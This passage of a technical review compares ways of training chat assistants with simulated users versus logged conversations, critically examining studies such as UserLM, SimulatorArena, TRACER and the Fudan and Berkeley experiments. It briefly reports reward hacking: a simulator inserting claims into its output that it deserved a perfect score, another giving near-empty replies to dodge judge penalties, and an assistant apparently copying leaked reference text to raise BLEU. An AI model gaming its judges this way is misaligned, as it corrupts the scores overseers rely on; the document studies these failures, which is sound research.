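First, GPT-4o reads each logged conversation and writes a short summary of the user's goal. The summary has to be vague. Without any goal, developers can't steer the simulator toward a task, but with a fully detailed one it just repeats the details. A conversation with *n* user messages then gives *n* + 1 training examples. The conversation about turning a website into a PDF would give three:

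1. Given the goal, write the opening request.
2. Given the goal, the opening request and the assistant's list of steps, write "Can you do that for me?"
3. Given the goal and the whole conversation, including the assistant's apology, output a special token that marks the end.

The loss for each example is

loss = −Σ log π(*u*ᵢ | goal, conversation so far, *u*₁ … *u*ᵢ₋₁)

where *u*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the user's message, or the end token. The assistant's words influence the prediction but add nothing to the loss, so the model gets no practice in writing them. The end token matters because most real users leave without saying so, and a simulator needs some way to do the same.

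Naous and colleagues trained user simulators on 343,951 English WildChat conversations, which gave just over a million examples. They split the data by user, so nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test sets. They started from a base version of Llama 3, which had only learned to predict text; versions already trained as assistants made worse simulators.

### UserLM against prompted simulators

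The researchers compared UserLM with assistant models prompted to be brief, spread information over several messages and make occasional typos. Real users' messages came from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages (%) | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
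| Overlap with the wording of the goal (%) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending where the real user stopped (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Probability that a person wrote it, by an AI detector (%) | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role (%) | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the goal (%) | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

UserLM was closest to people on every measure that had a human figure for comparison. In the test of whether simulators stay in role, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. In most cases, GPT-4o dropped the user role and tried to answer. GPT-4o-mini did so much less often, so the stronger assistant was again the worse simulator.

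In a further experiment, GPT-4o as the assistant solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, but no people attempted these tasks, so the success rate with real users is unknown. UserLM also added demands missing from the original task, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions, far more often than the GPT simulators did, so some of the drop may come from harder tasks rather than more natural users.

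The τ-bench results support this doubt. UserLM scored only 62.0 there, partly because it packed nearly twice as many names, codes and order numbers into each message as people did. It sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM's trouble following detailed instructions. UserLM learned from WildChat how people write to a chatbot, which is a different skill from playing a particular customer with a particular order.

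### Whether simulated ratings agree with people's

A simulator that doesn't write like a person could still be useful if it led to the same judgement of an assistant. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimulatorArena* with 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine assistants. About half were maths tutoring sessions, and in the rest people wrote an email, a blog post or a creative piece. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user with the same assistants and rated the resulting conversations.

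Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 averages for each task. They then compared how people and simulators ranked these averages, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a plain prompt that had GPT-4o reason before each message, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the individual user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

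The profiles describe what a user knows or prefers, how they write, and how they interact, such as whether they ask for explanations or give only minimal answers. In tutoring, interaction style alone worked best. For writing documents, the simulator needed the full profile, since the user supplies much of the content. Writing style alone helped little in either task. Profiles also brought message length closer to people's. In tutoring, people's messages averaged 15.5 words, compared with 89.5 for the plain simulator and 23.5 for the best profile-based one. But as the profiles got longer, GPT-4o followed each instruction about interaction less reliably, and it still made fewer grammatical mistakes than people do.

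When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the person with a simulated user lowered the correlation by only 0.06 for tutoring but by 0.19 for writing. The nine assistants also differed widely in ability. In the writing task, people rated all of them about equally except two weak Phi-3 models, so much of the agreement there may come from recognising those two. As with WildBench, telling apart two versions of one assistant is harder than telling apart assistants this different.

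GPT-4o also extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then imitated. This shows that a simulator can stand in for a user whose conversation already exists, but a developer has no such record for a new user. Simulation is attractive because it is cheaper. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while a human one cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending on the task.

### Rewards for passing as the user

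Fine-tuning on logs teaches a simulator to predict one particular message, though the same person might have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for messages that a judge model couldn't tell from the real user's. The judge sees the user's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, one real and one generated. It gives a score *s* from 1 (the real message is clearly the user's) to 7 (the generated one is), and the reward is

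*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A message that leaves the judge undecided scores 4 and earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the maximum of 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator learned to write messages that seemed more human than the real ones.

The group then showed 360 people pairs of real and generated messages and asked which the user had written. In chat, they chose the generated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned and 50% for one rewarded for similar content. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time, so the simulator may be matching readers' idea of the user slightly better than the user's own messages did, which is the error the cap was meant to prevent. In Reddit discussions, the figure was 50%, compared with 41% for fine-tuning alone, though people found those messages harder to judge.

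Simulated users can sound human and still make different choices from real people. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used customer-service logs from a mobile app in which businesses try to get customers to leave their contact details. In the test set, 51.2% of the real customers did so. When general-purpose models played those customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 79.7% (Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, from ByteDance). A sales assistant trained with Claude's simulated customers would almost always be refused, while one trained with Doubao's would practise on customers who are easily persuaded.

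TRACER fine-tunes a simulator on the logs, then trains it with reinforcement learning over whole conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each real customer's level of interest at every turn. The simulator predicts its own level of interest as it talks with the business's assistant. Its reward depends on whether the final level matches the real customer's and whether interest rose and fell in a similar order. The comparison allows interest to change at different speeds. If a real customer's interest went 2, 2, 3, 4 and the simulated one's went 2, 3, 4, the sequences match, with only a small penalty for the difference in length.

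| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Customers leaving details (%) | Outcome matches the real customer's (%) | People who spotted the real conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 79.2 | 49.5 |

When a general-purpose model played the customer, annotators comparing a real conversation with a simulated one identified the real one more than 98% of the time. Fine-tuning alone lowered this to 61.8%, not far from guessing, but the simulated customers left their details less than a quarter as often as real ones. Reinforcement learning corrected the average rate of leaving details, though individual outcomes were still wrong about a fifth of the time. All the training data came from one kind of sales conversation.

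Simulators can also learn to exploit the judge models that score them, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers behind the τ-bench study found when they built a general simulator, OSim-8B. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version learned to insert claims that its own social relationships deserved a perfect score. Another learned to say little more than "I'm fine", because the judge took off points for mistakes and short replies contain few. After the researchers changed the rewards, OSim-8B scored 93.2 on τ-bench for its reactions to problems, almost the same as people's 93.5. Its overall index was 75.6, just below DeepSeek-V3.1's, according to a model card hosted by FriendliAI.

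### The remaining gap with WildChat users

Averages can hide a lack of variety. If half of users are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always moderately friendly may match the average and resemble nobody. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared whole distributions. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 500 types. If *P* is the share of real users of each type, *Q* the share of simulated ones and *M* the average of the two, the gap is

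½ Σ *P* log(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q* ÷ *M*)

which is zero when the shares are identical.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion (fine-tuned) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |

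Even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users in coding as real users were from each other, and about twenty times as far in writing. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced requests for alternatives and complaints about errors quite well, but it missed the terse, businesslike users and produced too many who exchanged greetings and thanks. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a judge model rated real WildChat messages 4.07 for resemblance to a user and a strong model's reconstructions 2.94. The largest difference was in how they paced information.

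The WildChat ranking conflicts with results from τ-bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly and HumanLM-opinion came last of 31 simulators with a score of 46.9. Simulated customers in τ-bench must follow a detailed script, whereas the WildChat simulators had only a short goal, and the two studies measured behaviour differently. The WildChat comparison is more relevant to ordinary chat, though it probably overstates UserLM's performance because UserLM was trained on some of the same conversations.

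Using several simulators helps if they behave differently. Many behave alike, especially those from the same developer, so agreement among them is weak evidence about people. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226, and mixing either of them with UserLM reduced the writing gap to 0.401.

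## Fudan University: how errors grow with logs and with simulators

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University used the same mathematics to describe the history mismatch that comes from training on logs and the simulator gap that comes from training with a simulator. They derived an upper bound for each, then trained a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, both ways. Another language model stood in for real users in the experiment, and no people took part.

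### Two bounds of the same form

Suppose a conversation has *H* turns, numbered from 0 to *H* − 1, and the reward for each reply lies between −*R* and *R*. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The first bound compares π with a reference policy π′, such as the older model that wrote the replies in a log. For each turn *i*, take a history *h* from the reference policy's conversations and add up the differences between the two policies' probabilities over all possible replies *y*:

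εᵢ = E[ Σ |π(*y* | *h*) − π′(*y* | *h*)| ]

E is the average over such histories. The deviation εᵢ is 0 if the policies behave identically and 2 if they never give the same reply. At 0.1, their probabilities overlap by 95%. The bound is

|*J*(π) − *J*(π′)| ≤ *R* Σ (*H* − *i*) εᵢ

summed over all turns. The weight *H* − *i* is the number of turns that a deviation at turn *i* can affect, counting turn *i* itself.

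To see where the weights come from, let Δₜ be the difference between the two policies' histories at turn *t*, measured in the same way. Both policies start from the same opening messages, so Δ₀ = 0. The same users then respond to both, which cannot widen a difference that already exists. Each turn therefore adds at most its own deviation:

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ

The average rewards at turn *t* can differ by at most *R*(Δₜ + εₜ). With a deviation of 0.1 at every turn, this limit is 0.1*R* at the first turn, 0.2*R* at the second and 0.5*R* at the fifth. The limits add up to 1.5*R* over five turns and 5.5*R* over ten. Over *H* turns, they add up to 0.1*R* × *H*(*H* + 1) ÷ 2, which grows roughly with the square of *H*.

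The second bound keeps the policy fixed and changes the user. Let δᵢ be the summed difference between the probabilities of a person's next message and a simulator's, given the same history and the same reply. The average is over the conversations that the policy has with people. Then

|*J*(π with people) − *J*(π with the simulator)| ≤ *R* Σ (*H* − *i*) δᵢ

The proof follows the same steps, and a gap of 0.1 per turn again gives 1.5*R* for five turns and 5.5*R* for ten. It also assumes that real and simulated conversations start the same way. In the Fudan experiment, the simulator also wrote the opening message, and any difference between its openings and real ones would carry through every later turn.

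### What the bounds leave open

Both results are upper limits rather than measurements of loss. The first limits how far two policies' results can differ in either direction, so a large bound leaves as much room for improvement as for decline. A policy that never deviated from the old model would get the same results, so any improvement requires some deviation. Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that log training "fails to guarantee long-horizon interactive performance", but the theorem holds for any two policies, however developers trained them, so it doesn't guarantee the performance of a simulator-trained policy either.

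A small change to the proof gives a more relevant limit, on the difference between a policy's score on logged histories, which training on logs is meant to raise, and its score on histories it generates itself. Only the differences in history count here, so the limit is 1.0*R* for five turns and 4.5*R* for ten. Logs could mislead a developer by up to this much at that deviation, but experiments are needed to measure the actual error.

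The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how a learner that makes one mistake can reach situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. Its method lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in the situations that result. The analogy with chat is loose. GPT-3.5 is not an expert that a newer model should match, so differing from it is not necessarily worse. A simulated user also differs from the expert, because it reacts to a reply without supplying a better one.

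Even for imitation, squared growth is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the older limit as the smaller of *H* and ε*H*², where *H* is the number of steps and ε is the learner's chance of guessing the expert's action wrongly, so squared growth cannot continue indefinitely. It also proves that in the worst case a learner that can keep consulting the expert does no better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that when the total reward has a fixed cap, the error from copying stored demonstrations need not grow with the number of steps. The error did not grow with the number of steps in the paper's tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

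The Fudan experiment has such a cap, because it rewards only the final result. The sum over rewarded turns has a single term, so the first bound shrinks to *R* Σ εᵢ, which grows in proportion to *H*. For the experiment's maximum of seven exchanges and a deviation of 0.1, this bound drops from 2.8*R* to 0.7*R*. Because the rewards run from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, it then halves to 0.35. The squared growth in the paper's summary therefore does not describe the training the paper tests.

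A deviation of 0.1 is also optimistic. The formulas compare whole messages word for word, so if people always typed "thanks" where the simulator typed "thank you", δ would be 2, the maximum. Two language models also rarely write the same long reply. With a deviation of 2 at every turn, the bound for five turns is 30*R*, but two totals can never differ by more than 10*R*, so the bounds probably rule out nothing for realistic chat.

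The second one still helps to show how much a simulator gap can lower scores. Let policy A be the best one with the simulator and policy B the best one with people. A scores at least as well as B with the simulator, so B's lead over A with people cannot exceed the sum of the two policies' gaps between simulator and human scores. In the cover letter example, where the simulator answered questions 90% of the time and people 40%, policy A asks questions and scores 3 points lower with people than with the simulator. Policy B drafts immediately and scores the same with either. The developers could therefore lose at most 3 points by trusting the simulator, and they actually lose 0.6. With δ = 1 and a top reward of 9, the Fudan formula gives a limit of 9 for policy A's gap alone.

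Since the two bounds have the same form, the theory alone cannot rank the methods. Ranking them would require actual values for the deviations and some measure of how much each one affects the result. A simulator that thanks people too often and one that never rejects a bad draft could have the same δ but affect the result differently.

### Whether errors pile up in practice

Studies have found different patterns in how accuracy changes over long conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the steepest decline. Three models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns of a dialogue and about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy also fell in dialogues where the questions stayed easy, but in those dialogues it was 82–86% after turn 20 when the models received a verified summary of the situation instead of the dialogue history.

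*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that performance drops early and then changes little. When a simulated user gave 15 models a task piece by piece, their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. The researchers then split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. If errors had compounded at every turn, performance would have declined steadily as the number of pieces grew.

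The effect is less consistent in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the models write their final answers again. Across 2,973 conversations, automatic scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also selected 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. The damage came from particular replies, whereas the bound includes a penalty for every turn. Because the user's messages stayed fixed, these tests don't measure any harm that comes from a user reacting to a mistake.

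Real conversations also give the assistant fresh starts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that 36.4% of user messages in multi-turn chats made sense on their own. In other cases, mistakes carried over. One user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later for code using a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code into the new program and introduced a bug. When it could not see its earlier reply, it wrote correct code.

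### Editing articles and solving maths problems

Wang and colleagues used CollabLLM's maths task and its writing task, which they call editing. They trained Gemma with GRPO, using 32 attempts per prompt. The reward for maths was 1 if a judge model, Qwen3-235B, marked the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for editing was the finished document's BLEU score.

BLEU measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a reference text. It is the geometric mean of four shares: the shares of the text's single words and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur in the reference. Texts shorter than the reference lose points. If the reference is "a hopeful outlook can improve your health", a version that ends in "mood" instead of "health" matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 two-word sequences, 4 of 5 three-word sequences and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, so it scores 81 out of 100.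 "A positive attitude makes you healthier" scores 0, although it means much the same as the reference.

A better article that uses different words can therefore score lower. *BLEUBERI* (2025) notes that BLEU has matched human judgement poorly in translation, summarisation and other fields, but also found it surprisingly effective as a training reward. The Fudan experiment used BLEU as both reward and test, so a fall in BLEU at least shows that training failed to raise the score it was meant to raise.

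The group compared three kinds of training. One used GRPO on fixed histories from stored conversations, which the paper calls offline logs. The other two used simulated rollouts, with either a prompted Qwen2.5-7B or a fine-tuned version of it playing the user. The table also includes the group's reproduction of CollabLLM. Each test had 200 items, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

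| Training | Editing: BLEU | Editing: tokens | Maths: correct (%) | Maths: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2,470 | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 1,760 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2,380 | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 1,630 |
| Stored conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3,090 | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 1,630 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4,000 | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 1,970 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2,270 | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 1,860 |

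According to the paper's summary, interactive training significantly outperforms training on stored histories. In maths, training with either simulator did produce higher scores. The fine-tuned simulator led by 6.5 points, or 13 problems out of 200, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference. The prompted one led by 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

On editing, by contrast, the model trained with the prompted simulator scored 7.7 points below the one trained on stored conversations and 6.1 below Gemma with no further training. These gaps are far larger than the spread between runs. The prompted simulator still trails stored conversations in the paper's own average over the two tasks, by 57.7 to 59.4. The fine-tuned simulator had the highest editing score, but its 0.8-point lead over stored conversations is smaller than either method's standard deviation.

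The spread probably also understates the uncertainty. The main text mentions different random seeds, but the paper's checklist describes three evaluation runs. If the group trained each model only once and tested it three times, the spread doesn't include variation between training runs.

### Why editing got worse

Wang and colleagues blame the prompted simulator. They write that it accepted wrong answers too readily and gave away parts of the solution too early, and that the policy learned to exploit this. Leaks are the more plausible cause here, because the reward came from comparing the final document with the reference, so approval alone earned nothing. The simulated user could see the reference article, and if it pasted in passages, Gemma could raise its BLEU score by copying them. Copying would fail with a user who gave less away. The paper does not report how often either behaviour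 occurred, or how Gemma scored on editing with the simulator it trained with. Without that score, we can't tell whether Gemma adapted to the wrong user or its training simply went badly.

Maths may not have shown this effect because it depends less on the user. Once the assistant has the problem, it can solve it alone, whereas someone who wants an article has to supply much of the content. Similarly, in SimulatorArena, replacing people with a simulator reduced agreement with human ratings more for writing than for maths tutoring.

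The theory attributes the gain in maths to the assistant learning to recover from its own mistakes by practising on its own histories, but the paper's examples suggest another explanation. The paper examines 29 problems that the untrained model got wrong and the model trained with the fine-tuned simulator got right. It labels 62% of these improvements "direct problem solving", meaning that the trained model reached the answer without a string of failed attempts. The trained model got only about 18 more problems right overall, so it must have got roughly ten wrong that the untrained model got right.

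One of the 29 involved finding where the function √(√(*x*² − 16) − 3) is defined. Untrained Gemma merged the two numbers into *x*² − 19 and kept doing so despite repeated corrections. The trained model solved the problem in its first reply, so it had no error to recover from. It also had an easier start, because its simulated user typed out the function in the opening message, while the untrained model's user at first mentioned only that the function had nested roots.

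### Who played the user

The fine-tuning data were conversations between untrained Gemma and Qwen3-235B, which played the user with essentially CollabLLM's instructions, although the paper describes them as "real human multi-turn interactions". The group collected 1,860 of these conversations for maths and 16,028 for editing, and trained the simulator to reproduce Qwen3-235B's side. The paper's conclusion also credits a reward for realism, but its limitations section lists that reward as future work.

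Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final test. The fine-tuned simulator had been trained to imitate that same user and the prompted one had not, although Wang and colleagues call the test independent of the simulators used in training. The 8.5-point difference between the two in editing is good evidence that an assistant does better when its training user resembles its test user, which is the practical implication of the second bound, but it is not evidence that either simulator resembled people.

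There is some reason to doubt that Qwen3-235B behaves like real users. It scored 71.1 on Zhou and colleagues' index of similarity to real users, barely above the untuned Qwen2.5-7B and far below people. Its writing style was closer to people's than the smaller model's was (60.8 against 35.2), but its reactions to problems were further away (56.3 against 74.8). Fine-tuning a simulator on Qwen3-235B's messages might make it less realistic when the assistant has made a mistake.

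The stored conversations were unusually favourable for training. Their user messages also came from Qwen3-235B, so they matched the test user's style, and untrained Gemma had written the assistant's replies, so the history mismatch was small when training began. WildChat logs have neither advantage for a new model, though their users are real. The comparison also changed more than the histories, because the simulator-trained models learned from how whole conversations ended, as in the REFUEL experiments. The paper doesn't specify how it scored a reply in the middle of a stored conversation, where no finished document exists yet.

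In a reference result from the same paper, changing only the user raised untrained Gemma's maths accuracy by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the best training did (9.2 points). With this user, which the group calls a privileged "proxy human", Gemma scored 89.7% in maths and 36.2 in editing. It is unclear how the proxy human differed from the ordinary test user, since both could see the reference answer.

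### CollabLLM on a different model

In the group's reproduction, CollabLLM's method barely changed Gemma's scores. The editing score rose by 0.9, within the spread between runs, and maths accuracy stayed at 82.3%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training without live conversations has a fundamental limit. But their own training on stored conversations, which also used no live ones, did slightly better on both tasks.

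The original results differ less from the Fudan group's than they seem to. Of the four versions that Wu and colleagues trained, the Fudan group reproduced only the one with offline DPO. That version had raised Llama's editing score by 4.2 points and its maths accuracy by 4.5. However, the Fudan group ran untrained Gemma with a prompt to ask clarifying questions, so the matching baseline is Llama with a similar prompt. Against that baseline, offline DPO had gained only 1.4 points in editing and 3 in maths.

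Gemma also had less room to improve in maths, since it already solved most of the problems. The Fudan group did not measure interactivity, where Wu and colleagues had found by far the largest effect. For writing, the judge model had rated the prompted Llama 62 for interactivity, and offline DPO raised that to 82. The reproduction gives reason to doubt that the offline version improves a newer model's finished work, but it did not test whether the assistant became more pleasant to work with.

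## UC Berkeley: logged conversations compared with four simulated users

The Fudan experiment used a language model in place of real users throughout. Suh and colleagues instead trained on real WildChat logs and had people judge some of the results. Their May 2026 paper comes closest to directly comparing single-turn training with simulated rollouts, but it is mainly about the choice of simulator. Single-turn training appears only in an appendix, and the human study did not include the log-trained assistant.

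### One model, five kinds of training

All the assistants in the main experiment began as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Suh and colleagues trained five copies with GRPO and kept the original for comparison. During training, the same two judge models scored all five copies from 0 to 10 on the same criteria. The copies differed in where the user's messages came from.

| Training | Opening message | Later user messages |
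|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted simulator | Simulator | Simulator |
| Prompted simulator with real openings | WildChat user | Simulator |
| Prompted simulator with personalities | WildChat user | Simulator, playing one of several characters |
| Fine-tuned simulator | WildChat user | Simulator trained on WildChat users' messages |
| Logs (single-turn training) | WildChat user | WildChat users, responding to a GPT model |

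All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the fine-tuned one had no advantage in size. The basic simulator used CollabLLM's instructions. The characters in the third row included an impatient user, one who typed carelessly, and one who strayed into questions the assistant couldn't answer, such as what a colleague would think of the plan.

The simulators therefore became more realistic in steps, and comparing neighbouring rows shows roughly what each step contributed. The log-trained assistant differs from the simulator-trained ones in its earlier replies, its later user messages and its reward, so the experiment can't show which of these caused any gap in performance between them.

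The judges' instructions may also have introduced a little information about later turns into single-turn training. They include a goal summary based on the whole logged conversation, which could reveal some of the user's later requests to a judge scoring a reply to the opening message. The judge could then favour a reply that anticipated those requests.

### Single replies to real conversations

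On WildBench, the three judge models that voted on the checklist items (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had played no part in training. When two assistants' replies satisfied equally many items, the tie counted as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ number of tasks

| Opponent | Log-trained assistant's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 67.9 ± 2.6 |
| Trained with the basic prompted simulator | 63.0 ± 2.7 |
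| Trained with the prompted simulator with real openings | 57.3 ± 2.7 |
| Trained with the prompted simulator with personalities | 57.9 ± 2.7 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 49.3 ± 2.8 |

The figures after ± give 95% confidence intervals. A win rate of 67.9% means that the log-trained assistant's wins over the original model outnumbered its losses by about 36 per 100 tasks. It also clearly beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator. Against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, the interval runs from 46.5% to 52.1%, so neither is shown to be better.

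The checklist results show the same pattern. The original model satisfied 51.1% of the items, the assistant trained with the personalities 57.7%, the log-trained assistant 61.0%, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 61.5%. A WildBench task has about 11 items, so the original satisfied nearly six of them on average and the two best assistants about seven. The simulator with the personalities, the best prompted one of this size, produced about two thirds of the improvement that came from training on the logs, which requires no simulator.

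WildBench's format favours single-turn training. GPT models also wrote the earlier replies in both the logged conversations and WildBench, so the test can't reveal any harm from the history mismatch. Suh and colleagues therefore consider the tie a good result for the fine-tuned simulator. That is fair, but single-turn training's advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Most WildBench conversations are short, and Lin and colleagues report that only a little over 20% have several turns. An assistant trained in rollouts that start with real opening messages also gets a lot of practice at answering them.

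WildBench's original scoring methods correlate highly with human votes, but those correlations don't directly support results based on counts of checklist items.

The Berkeley researchers repeated the simulator experiments with a smaller assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the simulators ranked in the same order. Before training, this assistant satisfied 33.5% of checklist items. Training raised this to 36.1% with the basic prompted simulator, 37.8% with real openings, 39.1% with personalities and 42.9% with the fine-tuned simulator. Real openings account for a quarter of the 6.8-point gap between the basic and fine-tuned simulators. The results don't include a version of the smaller model trained on logs, so the comparison with logs comes only from the 3-billion-parameter assistant.

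### Whole conversations with simulated users

In another test, the assistants held conversations of up to five user messages with each of the four simulators and with a fifth that none of the assistants had trained with. Suh and colleagues made the fifth by fine-tuning on a later WildChat release, after removing conversations that also appeared in the first release. The training judges scored the results, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 100.

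| Simulated user in the test | Original | Basic prompted | Real openings | Personalities | Logs | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Prompted, personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later logs | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |

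Each column after the first shows the scores of one assistant, labelled by how it was trained. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest in every row, leading the log-trained assistant by between 0.9 and 2.2 points. The test favours this assistant because it resembles the assistant's training in format and uses the same judges. In one row, the simulated user is also the one it trained with. But it also led with the four simulated users that neither assistant had encountered in training, so familiarity with one simulator doesn't explain the whole lead.

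The log-trained assistant had never practised a whole conversation, but its gains over the original model were 91% to 96% as large as those of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When tested with either fine-tuned user, it also outscored all three assistants that had trained in whole conversations with prompted simulators. With the fifth simulated user, it led those three by 4.1 to 7.9 points. These results suggest that writing single replies to real users prepared an assistant for realistic users better than practising five-turn conversations with an unrealistic one.

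These results also give a rough idea of how much the history mismatch matters. WildBench supplied the earlier replies, but here the log-trained assistant had to continue from its own. It also had no training in looking ahead and no experience with simulated users. Even with all these disadvantages, the gap in the judges' scores over five turns was at most 2.2 points out of 100, much smaller than the losses the Fudan bounds allowed.

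Even the small lead is uncertain, because the confidence intervals, about 0.2 or 0.3 points either way, reflect which conversations were in the test but not luck in training. The paper lists only one run for each combination of assistant and simulator. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained booking agents with simulated customers and found that three runs of one configuration differed by 6.1 points in task success. That figure isn't directly comparable to Berkeley's judge scores, but it is a reason not to rely much on a lead of one or two points from single runs. The ranking of the simulators is more secure than the ranking of logs against the fine-tuned simulator, because the simulators came in the same order for two sizes of assistant.

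The test also shows why developers shouldn't evaluate an assistant only with the simulated user it trained with. The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator, 0.2 points below the best. With the fine-tuned user it scored 72.9, which was 9.6 points below the best. Schatzmann and colleagues found the same pattern in 2005 with simulated callers.

Suh and colleagues also compared how scores changed with conversation length for two assistants, one trained using the fine-tuned simulator and one using the prompted simulator with real openings. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the scores of the one trained with the prompted simulator fell much faster. When the prompted simulator played the user, both assistants' scores and the gap between them stayed roughly constant. Suh and colleagues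 suggest that the prompted simulator's orderly, cooperative follow-ups are no harder to answer late in a conversation than early on.

The gap may widen partly because the two assistants' long conversations involved different requests. The comparison groups conversations by length, and an assistant's replies affect when its user leaves. The analysis didn't include the log-trained assistant, so it doesn't show whether an assistant trained on logs falls further behind as its own replies accumulate.

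### What 283 people preferred

For the human study, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The study included the original model, the assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. It did not include the log-trained assistant or the two trained with the more realistic prompted simulators.

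Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing on a topic chosen from a list. They first answered a few questions about their plans, such as who the audience was, then had at least five exchanges in which two anonymous assistants replied side by side, in random positions. After each pair of replies, the participant picked the better one and explained the choice in at least 12 words, and the conversation continued from that reply. The typical participant took 78 seconds to write a message and 128 seconds to decide. The study paid participants $10.

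| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator's assistant against the original | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator's assistant against the basic prompted simulator's | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |
| Basic prompted simulator's assistant against the original | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |

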